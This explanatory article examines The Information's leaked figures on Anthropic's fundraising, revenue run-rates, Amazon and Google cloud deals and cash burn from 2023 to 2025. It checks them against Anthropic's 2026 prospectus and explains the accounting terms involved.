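# The Information's reporting on Anthropic's funding, revenue and cloud ties, 2023 to 2025

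## The outlet, the company and how to read a leaked figure

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, was privately owned and published little about its finances. Much of what outsiders knew about its fundraising, sales and dealings with Amazon and Google came from The Information, a subscription news site that often reported the numbers first, mostly from unnamed sources. Other outlets, including Reuters, repeated the figures, and people used them to argue over whether a company founded for AI safety was joining a commercial race. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, or Form S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Readers can use it to check many of the leaked figures.

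### The Information and Anthropic

Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, launched The Information in late 2013 and owns it. In early 2023 it had about 60 staff and charged $399 a year, according to Axios' *The Information launches new subscription product for data and charts* (2023). Lessin would not give Axios a subscriber count; the nearest public number was 360,000 "active readers", which included people who had only signed up for free newsletters. The Information tells advertisers that its subscribers are startup founders, venture capitalists and technology decision makers, so a good part of the audience invests in, sells to or competes with the companies it covers. Lessin's approach is to have reporters cover narrow beats for a long time, "gathering string around companies and people" (New York Times interview, quoted in Roush, 2025, *Lessin on how The Information’s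 tech coverage differs*). Kate Clark wrote the site's early report on Anthropic's 2023 funding. Stephanie Palazzolo, whom the site hired from Insider to write a newsletter on AI, covered Anthropic's revenue with Juro Osawa and Natasha Mascarenhas.

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with five others after leaving OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. In early 2023 the company had, as Clark put it in The Information, "made very little revenue". It also needed a lot of computing, because training a large model occupies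 thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Young companies usually rent these chips from a cloud provider, so investors had to fund the computing long before revenue from customers could cover it. Clark noted that Google and Microsoft had their own reasons to invest in AI startups, because doing so could give them access to the technology and future customers for their rented servers.

### How private figures reach the press

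A private company in the United States has no general duty to publish its accounts, but it has to show them to many people when it raises money. Prospective investors, including those who later drop out, see past revenue and forecasts, as do their lawyers and advisers. Existing shareholders receive updates, and cloud partners know what they sell on the company's behalf and what it spends with them.

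Some of these people gain when a number gets out. Newsquawk's 2026 market note *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* describes how companies and their bankers use the press ahead of a stock market listing to "anchor valuation expectations" before investors see audited detail. The same plausibly applies to a private round, since an investor who reads that others will pay a high price has less room to bargain. Existing shareholders like to see their stake rise in value, and a rival may want an unflattering number published. Bankers have an interest too. When Valida Pau and Sri Muppidi reported in The Information in March 2026 that bankers expected Anthropic to raise more than $60 billion by going public, those bankers were competing for the job of selling the shares.

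Reporters who depend on such people have to stay on good terms with them. A profile in the Columbia Journalism Review reported "grumbling" that Lessin was too close to the people the site covers. Lessin acknowledges that the site sometimes does business with those companies, such as event sponsorships, but says this never affects coverage. There is no sign of this in the Anthropic reports. The site also gets its figures through these close relationships, so they likely come from people with something at stake.

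A reader can reasonably infer from attributions such as "a person with direct knowledge" or "people familiar with the matter" that the reporter knows who the person is and believes that he or she saw the document or took part in the talks. These attributions don't show whether the person stands to profit, whether the document was complete or current, or whether any accountant had checked it. A second source helps less than it seems to if both people read the same investor presentation, because they can confirm only what the company told investors, not whether it was right. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*, a 2026 article on a run-rate that came from one unnamed person, advised treating figures that a company shares selectively before a share sale as "directional rather than definitive".

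### What $1.4 billion annualized means

In March 2025 Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo wrote in The Information that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $1.4 billion, citing one person who had seen the numbers. Annualized revenue, also known as run-rate, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it measures the current pace of revenue. Dividing $1.4 billion by 12 gives monthly revenue of about $117 million, which the reporters gave as "more than $115 million a month".

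The $1.4 billion figure is about $117 million of monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, and Anthropic had not yet earned that total in any calendar year. The end-of-2024 figure works out to about $83 million a month. If the newer figure describes February, and January revenue was halfway between the two at $100 million, the company had taken in about $217 million in 2025 by the time the article appeared, less than a sixth of the annualized number.

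The article also gave two forecasts of 2025 revenue that the company had shown investors. The base case, which the company thought most likely, was $2 billion, and the optimistic case was $4 billion. The reporters judged that Anthropic would beat the base case if it kept growing as it had, but would have to speed up considerably to reach the optimistic one. If monthly revenue kept rising by the same dollar amount, about $17 million each month, the year would total $2.3 billion. If it kept rising by the same percentage, about 18% each month, the total would be $3.5 billion. Both totals fall between the two forecasts, as the reporters expected, but two run-rates weren't enough to tell which path the company was on.

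The method of annualizing revenue also varies. According to The Decoder, which relayed a later article in The Information, Anthropic multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13 and adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. For a business that earns a steady $1 million a day, multiplying January's revenue by 12 gives a run-rate of $372 million, multiplying a 28-day February's by 12 gives $336 million, and multiplying any four weeks' revenue by 13 gives $364 million.

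Recognized revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's service, the company recognizes $100 each month. A fast-growing company's run-rate can be far above any revenue figure in its accounts. The Next Web gave an example from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of a little over $11.5 billion implied a yearly pace of about $46 billion, while investors were hearing of a run-rate above $65 billion at the end of July. Both figures could be correct if July's revenue was much higher than in previous months.

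### Sales through a reseller

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By 2026 the marketplaces brought in more than 40% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The marketplaces keep a share of what customers pay, which gross revenue includes and net revenue excludes.

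Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, chiefly computing. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a marketplace, the cloud company keeps $25, and Anthropic spends $40 on computing to serve the customer.

| | Counted gross | Counted net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Computing cost | $40 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 47% |
| Reseller's share, as a separate expense | $25 | none |
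| Left over | $35 | $35 |

The company keeps $35 either way, but gross counting makes it look a third larger. It also makes the business look more profitable per dollar of sales if the company counts the reseller's share as a selling cost rather than a direct cost, as Anthropic does, according to The Decoder.

Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says the choice between reporting gross and net revenue depends largely on which company is the principal in the sale and which is the agent. The principal controls the relationship with the client and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and counts gross revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that when a customer spends $1 through a cloud partner,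 OpenAI records 20 cents and Anthropic records the whole dollar. One person said counting gross would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue.

The two companies have argued over how to count cloud sales. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, claimed in a memo that Anthropic's treatment inflates its headline numbers. In Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, doubted that either lab's run-rate reporting "would survive a Big Four audit". *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic kept to gross counting in its prospectus. A leaked Anthropic figure that counts cloud sales gross is therefore comparable with the prospectus, but not with an OpenAI figure.

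### Losses, cash and valuations

Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a period. A company that collects $100 million in a year and pays out $150 million has burned $50 million. Its operating loss, the loss from running the business, can be smaller. If $30 million of the payments bought servers that will last three years, the company records only $10 million of that as an expense in the first year, and its operating loss is $30 million.

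Net loss can be larger than either, because it includes financing items. Startups sometimes borrow through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $100 million note rises in value to $300 million because the shares have risen, the company may have to record a $200 million loss, although no money has left it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion but recorded a loss of $80 billion, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes to the revaluing of notes as the stock rose. Checking a leaked figure for cash burn against the net loss in the prospectus would therefore be very misleading.

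A reported valuation can be pre-money, the agreed worth of a company before new investment goes in, or post-money, its worth afterwards. If investors put $100 million into a company at $900 million pre-money, it is worth $1 billion post-money and they own 10% of it. If the $900 million was already the post-money figure, the same investment buys 11.1%. Clark's 2023 report specified that Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a $300 million investment at $4.1 billion "pre-investment", which makes $4.4 billion afterwards if nobody else adds money. In later rounds the two figures differ by several billion dollars, so two outlets can print different valuations for the same deal and both be right.

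### Three questions for each report

A leaked figure can be a fact, a forecast or an asking price. The March 2025 article contained one fact (the latest month's revenue) and two forecasts. A valuation that investors are still discussing is an asking price, and the talks may end at another number or fall through. A missed forecast alone is not evidence that the reporting was wrong, because the reporters may have relayed exactly what the company told its investors.

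The number of sources can differ between claims in the same article. Clark had two people for the Spark Capital investment and the $4.1 billion, but only one of them for the $400 million that Google had invested earlier. A reader who sees "two people familiar with the matter" near the top can easily assume it applies to everything below.

Readers can usually check a leaked figure for a completed funding round against the company's announcement. They can now check leaked revenue and losses against the prospectus, which Strauss and O'Reilly call the first "largely audited" look at Anthropic's finances. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, it breaks revenue down into six quarters, so a leaked monthly figure can at best be compared with the quarter it fell in. The prospectus gives less detail on the cloud companies. Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or how much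 it earns through each, so there is still no public record against which to check leaked figures on those points.

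## Funding talks and the Amazon and Google deals

From 2023 to 2025, the reports on Anthropic's funding were mostly right about who was investing but less reliable on price, which Anthropic and the investors were often still negotiating.

| Date of report | Terms reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2023 | $300 million led by Spark Capital at $4.1 billion pre-money | Round closed in May at $450 million |
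| October 3, 2023 | At least $2 billion from Google and others at $20 billion to $30 billion | Up to $2 billion from Google; the next round was priced lower |
| December 2023 | $750 million led by Menlo Ventures at $15 billion, possibly above $18 billion | A round closed in early 2024, apparently near these terms |
| September 23, 2024 | Talks at $30 billion to $40 billion | March 2025 round at $61.5 billion |
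| November 7, 2024 | Second multibillion-dollar Amazon investment, with wide use of Amazon's chips | $4 billion on November 22, with Amazon's chips in the deal |
| Summer 2025 | About $5 billion at $170 billion | $13 billion in September at $183 billion post-money |
| November 4, 2025 | Next round likely at $300 billion to $400 billion | $30 billion in February 2026 at $380 billion post-money |

### The 2023 rounds

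Kate Clark's report of March 8, 2023 correctly named Spark as the lead investor, but the round grew by half before it closed in May, with Google and Salesforce's venture arm among the other investors. Clark reported that Google had earlier invested $400 million, while the Financial Times reported $300 million for 10% of the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic raises another $300M, bringing its value to $4.1B* (2023). If the stake was 10%, an investment of $300 million values Anthropic at $3 billion, and $400 million values it at $4 billion. The $4 billion valuation is closer to the one Spark agreed to, but the price could easily have risen between the two deals, so the comparison doesn't show which figure is correct.

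On October 3, Clark, Anissa Gardizy and Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in The Information that Anthropic was seeking at least $2 billion, citing three people with direct knowledge. Two of them said the company had told investors to expect Google to join the round. One said Anthropic wanted a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, including the new money. Amazon had announced an investment of up to $4 billion the week before, but the reporters counted only the $1.25 billion it had initially committed. Amazon paid the other $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to Quartz.

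The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the terms of Google's investment. SiliconANGLE's *Google will reportedly invest up to $2B in OpenAI competitor Anthropic* (2023) relayed the Journal's October 27 report that Google would invest up to $2 billion, with $500 million upfront. The earlier October report was therefore right about Google and the rough amount.

In December The Information reported that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, would lead a $750 million round at a $15 billion valuation. The final valuation might exceed $18 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Anthropic reportedly in talks to raise $750M* (2023), but even that was below the bottom of the range reported in October. According to the October report, the asking price would make Anthropic's shares far more expensive than OpenAI's relative to revenue, which may be why investors did not pay it.

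Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Such notes often leave the share price to a later funding round, which lets an investor put in money before the company's valuation is settled.

### From $40 billion to $380 billion

The September 2024 report had a single source, an existing investor who had spoken to Anthropic's leaders. Gardizy and Clark wrote that a deal at $30 billion to $40 billion would roughly double the valuation from the round that closed early that year. That implies an earlier valuation of roughly $15 billion to $20 billion, so the Menlo round seems to have closed near the terms reported in December 2023.

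The valuation range from the September 2024 talks turned out to be far too low, even though existing investors gain from a high published valuation. The March 2025 round valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, about 50% above the top of the range. The talks had only just begun in September, and Anthropic's sales rose quickly in the following months. Since the October 2023 figure had been too high and this one was too low, readers could not have corrected for the sources' interests by marking every valuation down.

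Press reports in the summer of 2025 said Anthropic was raising about $5 billion at a $170 billion valuation. Anthropic (2025) announced a larger round of $13 billion at $183 billion post-money, which matches the reported valuation before the new money is added. In November, a source told The Information that the company had originally planned to raise only about $3.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump*.

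The same source expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $300 billion to $400 billion if it raised money again. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $30 billion raise in February 2026 at $380 billion post-money, which is within that range with or without the new money. Nine months later, Anthropic priced its IPO at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

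### Amazon's request in November 2024

On November 7, 2024, Gardizy reported in The Information that Amazon was discussing a second multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic, similar to its first $4 billion. This time, Amazon was asking Anthropic to use a large number of servers that ran on Amazon's own chips. Anthropic preferred Amazon's servers with Nvidia chips. Gardizy attributed all of this to one "person involved in the discussions", who could have been from either company.

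Amazon designs Trainium chips, mainly for training AI models, and Inferentia chips, for running them. The Decoder's *Amazon wants Anthropic to switch from Nvidia to Amazon chips* relayed from Gardizy's article that the size of the investment could depend on how many Amazon chips Anthropic agreed to use. It also relayed that Anthropic had accepted some Trainium servers under the 2023 deal but had mostly kept to Nvidia's chips. Gardizy's opening cited one person and described a request, while The Decoder cited "sources" and described a "key condition", so anyone who read only The Decoder's article would have thought the claim firmer than it was.

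Switching chips takes a developer a lot of engineering time. Training code relies on kernels, small programs that specify how a chip carries out operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. A kernel written for Nvidia's chips does not run on Trainium, and a hasty replacement may leave much of the new chip idle. Engineers have to rewrite the kernels, adapt the code that splits a model across thousands of chips, and check that training still gives the same results. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, was well established, while The Decoder described Trainium's software as less mature, so Anthropic could expect to find and fix more faults itself.

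Switching to Trainium also makes it harder for a developer to leave Amazon. Many cloud companies rent out Nvidia chips, so a developer that uses them can move its code to another company if it dislikes the prices. Amazon offers Trainium only in its own data centers, so a developer that has adapted its code to Trainium would have to redo much of that work to move elsewhere. This weakens its position in later negotiations with Amazon.

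Amazon's chips could still have been a good deal for Anthropic. Amazon executives had claimed that the chips could cut training costs by as much as 50% compared with Nvidia's, according to *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. If a training run costs $100 million on Nvidia chips, even a 25% saving would be $25 million, enough to pay for a lot of rewriting software. Amazon also benefited, because each Trainium server that Anthropic used reduced the number of expensive Nvidia chips Amazon had to buy.

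### The deal the companies announced

The two companies announced their agreement on November 22, fifteen days after Gardizy's article. Anthropic said that Amazon would invest another $4 billion, for a total of $8 billion, and remain a minority investor. Amazon said that Anthropic would use Trainium and Inferentia chips "to train and deploy its future foundation models". Anthropic also named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, as its primary training partner.

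The source was right that the investment would resemble the first one and that Amazon's chips would be part of it. Neither company gave a number of chips or said that the money depended on one. They also didn't mention that Anthropic had preferred Nvidia, though a joint announcement would be unlikely to include that. Anthropic wrote that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium and contributing to Amazon's software for it, which fits the claim that the software needed work.

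The announcement also left out Anthropic's valuation. *Amazon ploughs another $4 billion into Anthropic* (Wood, 2024) cited the range of $30 billion to $40 billion that The Information had reported in September. That range came from one investor's account of early talks, but by then it was the best public figure for the valuation at which Amazon might be investing.

Later evidence supports the source's claim about the number of chips. *AWS Building Trainium-Powered Supercomputer with Anthropic* (Parisi, 2024) reported that in December 2024 AWS was building a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium chips in collaboration with Anthropic. The link between Amazon's payments and Anthropic's chip use is harder to confirm. Amazon paid its $8 billion in parts, the last in the fourth quarter of 2025, but its filings don't tie the payments to chip use.

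A later contract does contain a link of this kind. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, an April 2026 agreement offers Anthropic up to $15 billion of further financing from Amazon in steps of $5 billion, each available as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. This doesn't prove that the 2024 deal had such a clause, but it makes the source's account more believable.

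Besides using Amazon's chips, Anthropic had agreed by late 2026 to buy capacity on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI. Keeping its models running on several kinds of chip takes engineering time, but it lets Anthropic move new work to whichever supplier has capacity.

### How an investor's money comes back

A cloud company that invests in an AI developer can get much of the money back as sales. Suppose it invests $1 billion, and the developer spends $800 million of that on servers that cost the cloud company $500 million to provide. The cloud company records $800 million in revenue and $300 million in profit, so the net cost of its stake is $700 million. Its shareholders see growing demand for its cloud, although the company supplied the customer's money. But if the developer would have rented the same servers with someone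 else's money, the investment has created no extra sales.

Anthropic told investors in May, apparently of 2023, that it planned to spend $285 million on cloud services that year, according to Pasricha in The Information's *Pro Weekly*. That is almost two thirds of the $450 million round it closed the same month. Amazon's first $1.25 billion would have covered that planned spending more than four times over.

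Two years later, Anthropic's revenue still didn't cover its computing. By Zinner's reading of the prospectus, the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, so at least half of that money had to come from investors or lenders. These included Amazon, Google and venture funds, but no public information shows whose money paid for the computing.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and their partners Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet to provide information about their deals, which allowed it to look at the contracts. A year later, FTC staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the contracts required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. According to the FTC, the partnerships had involved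 more than $20 billion of investment, though this includes Microsoft's money for OpenAI.

Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive startups of key inputs. Trainium raises the same concern, since a developer can be tied to a cloud by its code as well as its contract. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

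The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google in 2024 and did not pursue either case. In September it decided that Anthropic's UK sales and its overlap with Amazon were too small for the merger rules to apply. In November it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Both decisions were about whether the authority had the power to investigate, so they are not evidence of how much of the money returned to Amazon and Google.

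### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took Anthropic's minimum future obligations from the November 2, 2026 version of the prospectus and spread them evenly over each contract.

| Cloud company | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
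| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, although it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

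By EconoTimes' count, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026 and had offered another $15 billion. Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, on these figures it will receive more than three times that amount in cloud sales, before subtracting the cost of providing the servers, because of what Anthropic must spend with it by 2036.

But computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner, so sales more than covered them. The circular pattern fits 2023 to 2025, when Anthropic depended on investors to pay for its computing, better than it fits 2026. It could return if sales fell, because Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments.

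Amazon also has more to gain from its stake than from the cloud contract. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon valued its notes and shares in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice the minimum Anthropic must spend with it. The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, and their shares carry no general voting rights. The cap prevented $6.2 billion of Amazon's old notes from converting into shares. Amazon may choose to recover that loan by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

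Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. It offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets for Anthropic and to conditions in some of Anthropic's other computing contracts. A press report had earlier put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not use the minimum in the prospectus to confirm or correct that figure, because it was unclear whether the two cover the same agreements.

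Anthropic published the financing contracts with its prospectus but blacked out many of the terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists, among the blacked-out terms, the revenue targets tied to Google's money and the units of capacity tied to Amazon's. Outsiders can therefore see that Amazon's 2026 financing depends on computing capacity, but not how much capacity Anthropic needs in order to receive each $5 billion.

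## Revenue, cash burn and margins, checked against the 2026 prospectus

The Information's figures for Anthropic's 2025 sales closely match those in the prospectus. The revenue forecasts it relayed were nearly all too low, some by half or more. Its figures for cash burn and gross margin in 2023 and 2024 are harder to check, and two of them appear to conflict with other numbers.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results for the third quarter of 2026. The amended filing reports recognized revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and $33.242 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

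### The reported run-rates

The Information reported Anthropic's annualized revenue as $1.4 billion in March 2025, $4 billion on July 1 and nearly $5 billion around August 1. Anthropic later said it was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by August. These figures fit the leaked ones, but the leaks may have come from Anthropic's investor presentations, so recognized revenue is a better check.

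The table compares the run-rates with the filing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the figure for the first half of 2025. The figures for later quarters come from Sacra's totals, with subtraction where necessary. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) gives the run-rates from the end of 2025 onwards.

| Period | Recognized revenue | Yearly pace | Run-rates in or near the period |
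|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.4 billion (March), $4 billion (July 1) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.39 billion | $5.5 billion | Nearly $5 billion (about August 1) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.04 billion | $8.2 billion | $9 billion (end of year) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | $30 billion (April) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion (May) |

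The leaked 2025 figures are enough to estimate first-half revenue. If the March figure is for February and the July 1 figure is for June, monthly revenue rose from $117 million to $333 million in four months. Assuming January and February together brought in about $217 million, growth by the same percentage each month gives a half-year total of $1.16 billion, the same as in the filing. Growth by the same dollar amount each month gives $1.23 billion, 6% above the filing.

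The exact match is partly luck, since nobody outside the company knows how the pace changed between the two months. But the test would have revealed a large error. If the pace in June had been $3 billion instead of $4 billion, the first method would have given only about $990 million.

The August figure also fits third-quarter revenue, which averaged $462 million a month, as expected if the annual pace was nearly $5 billion in July and still rising. When the prospectus came out, Palazzolo wrote in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* that many of its details "weren't exactly new" because her colleagues and others had already reported them. She has an interest in saying so, but she is right about 2025 revenue.

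The oldest run-rate figure looks less solid. In autumn 2023 The Information reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $100 million. *Meet the father of Claude*, an article on the IPO by the investment firm InterCapital, puts it at roughly $87 million in January 2024. Anthropic may have rounded up for investors or counted signed contracts that weren't yet bringing in money, or its sales may have dipped. InterCapital's article should also be read with some care, because it repeats Dario Amodei's remark that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026, when recognized revenue slightly more than doubled from the previous quarter. Amodei was probably giving an annualized growth rate.

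### Why a $9 billion run-rate became $4.6 billion of revenue

Anthropic ended 2025 with a revenue run-rate of $9 billion but recognized about half that amount for the year, because monthly revenue rose from about $83 million at the start of the year to about $750 million in December. The monthly average was $382 million, and nearly 45% of the year's revenue came in the last quarter.

If monthly revenue had grown at a steady percentage rate from $83 million in December 2024 to $750 million in December 2025, the year's total would have been about $4.0 billion. The actual total was higher because sales grew fastest in the first half. The Information reported a run-rate of $4 billion in June, compared with $3 billion under steady growth. The two year-end numbers are therefore consistent without any unusual accounting.

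The gap for 2024 has the same cause. Press reports put that year's revenue at $381 million, while the year-end run-rate was about $1 billion. Accounts of the prospectus support the $381 million figure. The venture capitalist Tom Tunguz calculates from the filing that revenue grew 11.9-fold to $4.6 billion in 2025, which implies about $385 million for 2024. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of 12-fold growth, which implies about $382 million.

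If monthly revenue grew by a steady percentage from InterCapital's January figure to the $1 billion run-rate in December, the 2024 total would be about $389 million, within about 2% of the reported number. Starting from a $100 million run-rate gives about $405 million, which is also close, so we can't tell from the yearly total whether the autumn 2023 report was too high.

### The forecasts

The Information reported Anthropic's own forecasts, so the errors in this table are the company's. Each error is a percentage of the actual figure.

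| Forecast | Forecast amount | Actual amount | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-rate at end of 2024, first forecast | $500 million | About $1 billion | 50% too low |
| Run-rate at end of 2024, raised forecast | Over $850 million | About $1 billion | Up to 15% too low |
| 2025 revenue, base case (February 2025) | $2.2 billion | $4.585 billion | 52% too low |
| 2025 revenue, optimistic case (February 2025) | $3.7 billion | $4.585 billion | 19% too low |
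| 2025 revenue (November 2025) | $4.7 billion | $4.585 billion | 2.5% too high |
| 2026 revenue (November 2025) | About $15 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months | At least 55% too low |

Anthropic's 2025 revenue beat the $3.7 billion in its optimistic case by almost $900 million. It also beat the $4 billion in The Information's March article, which seems to be the same forecast, rounded. Readers in early 2025 had good reason to doubt the optimistic case, because it was nearly ten times Anthropic's 2024 revenue and the company was raising money and stood to gain from a high forecast.

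Anthropic beat its forecast partly because of Claude Code, a tool for writing software that was barely on sale when the company made the forecast. Claude Code launched widely in mid-2025 and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. But if its sales rose in a straight line from nothing, they added only about $250 million in 2025, less than a third of the amount by which Anthropic beat its optimistic case. Most of the extra revenue must have come from elsewhere, such as other companies paying to use Claude in their own products.

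The November 2025 forecast of that year's revenue was the only one that was too high. It was also the easiest to make, because ten months had already passed. Anthropic had recognized $2.545 billion by the end of September, so it was forecasting about $2.16 billion for the last quarter. Actual revenue for the quarter was $2.04 billion, about 5% less.

Anthropic's forecast for 2026, reported at the same time, was far off. The company passed $15 billion before the end of June. A reporter could have relayed two numbers from the same source on the same day, and been off by 2.5% on one and by more than half on the other.

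The two longest-range forecasts cover 2027 and 2028, which haven't begun. In February 2025 Anthropic forecast revenue of $12 billion to $34.5 billion for 2027. Its revenue in the twelve months to the end of September 2026 was already above the top of that range, at $35.3 billion, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter. In November 2025 it forecast up to $70 billion for 2028. Sacra estimates that its run-rate was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, so Anthropic would beat the 2028 forecast if it held that pace.

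Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported the slowdown in revenue growth from the amended filing. By Sacra's figures, revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% in the quarter before. Anthropic estimated that price cuts had reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

### Amazon's share of the sales

In September 2024 The Information reported that Amazon's share of the Claude sales it handled could reduce an $800 million run-rate by 25% to 50%. If that is correct, Anthropic would keep $400 million to $600 million of the headline figure.

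Later figures suggest that cuts this large were unlikely. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the prospectus that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A person familiar with the company's finances told Axios that counting those sales net of the cloud companies' share would lower revenue by about 6% to 10%. If half of all sales go through these marketplaces, the cloud companies keep an average of roughly 12% to 20% of each sale. At those rates, Anthropic would lose at most about 20% of its revenue even if it sold everything through Amazon.

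Amazon's terms may have been much harsher in 2024, when Anthropic was smaller and had fewer ways to reach customers. Or the 25% to 50% may have been Amazon's share of each sale it made, and someone then applied it to all of Anthropic's revenue. If half of the $800 million went through Amazon on those terms, Anthropic would have kept $600 million to $700 million. One unnamed person gave Axios its figure, which describes a different year, so it can't rule out the original range.

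The $800 million figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 total. Steady growth in annualized revenue from $87 million in January to $800 million in September and $1 billion in December would have produced about $485 million of revenue for the year, over a quarter more than the $381 million reported. The numbers fit better if the $800 million was a projection for later in the year, or if sales jumped just before the report.

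The prospectus counts revenue gross, so its totals for 2024 and 2025 include money that Amazon and the other clouds kept. If the clouds' share was also 6% to 10% of the total in 2025, net revenue for that year would be $4.1 billion to $4.3 billion instead of $4.585 billion.

### The cash burned in 2024

The Information reported that Anthropic burned $5.6 billion in cash in 2024. That is about $2.6 billion more than its reported operating loss of $2.98 billion for the year.

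In later periods the gap reversed, and Anthropic's operating loss was larger than the cash its operations used. In the first half of 2025 it had an operating loss of $2.1 billion but used only $1.5 billion of cash in its operations, according to Nolan. In the first half of 2026 it had an operating loss of $693 million while its operations brought in cash. This is common in growing software companies, which pay their staff partly in shares and often collect money from customers before they can count it as revenue.

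If both reported figures are right, something unusual must have happened in 2024. A large purchase of servers would explain it, but Tully found that Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets in the first half of 2026, when the company was far larger. Tully also judged that buying its own data center equipment was a new approach for Anthropic.

Anthropic more likely paid in advance for rented computing. If it paid $2.6 billion in 2024 for servers it would use later, the payment would count as cash burn that year and become an expense only as it used the servers. The cash figures for 2025 fit this explanation. In the first nine months, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense exceeded its revenue by $1.8 billion, before most of its other costs, but Sacra puts the cash its operations used at only about $2 billion. Anthropic may already have paid for some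 of that computing. But early payments from customers would also lower the cash used, and the yearly totals aren't detailed enough to tell the two apart.

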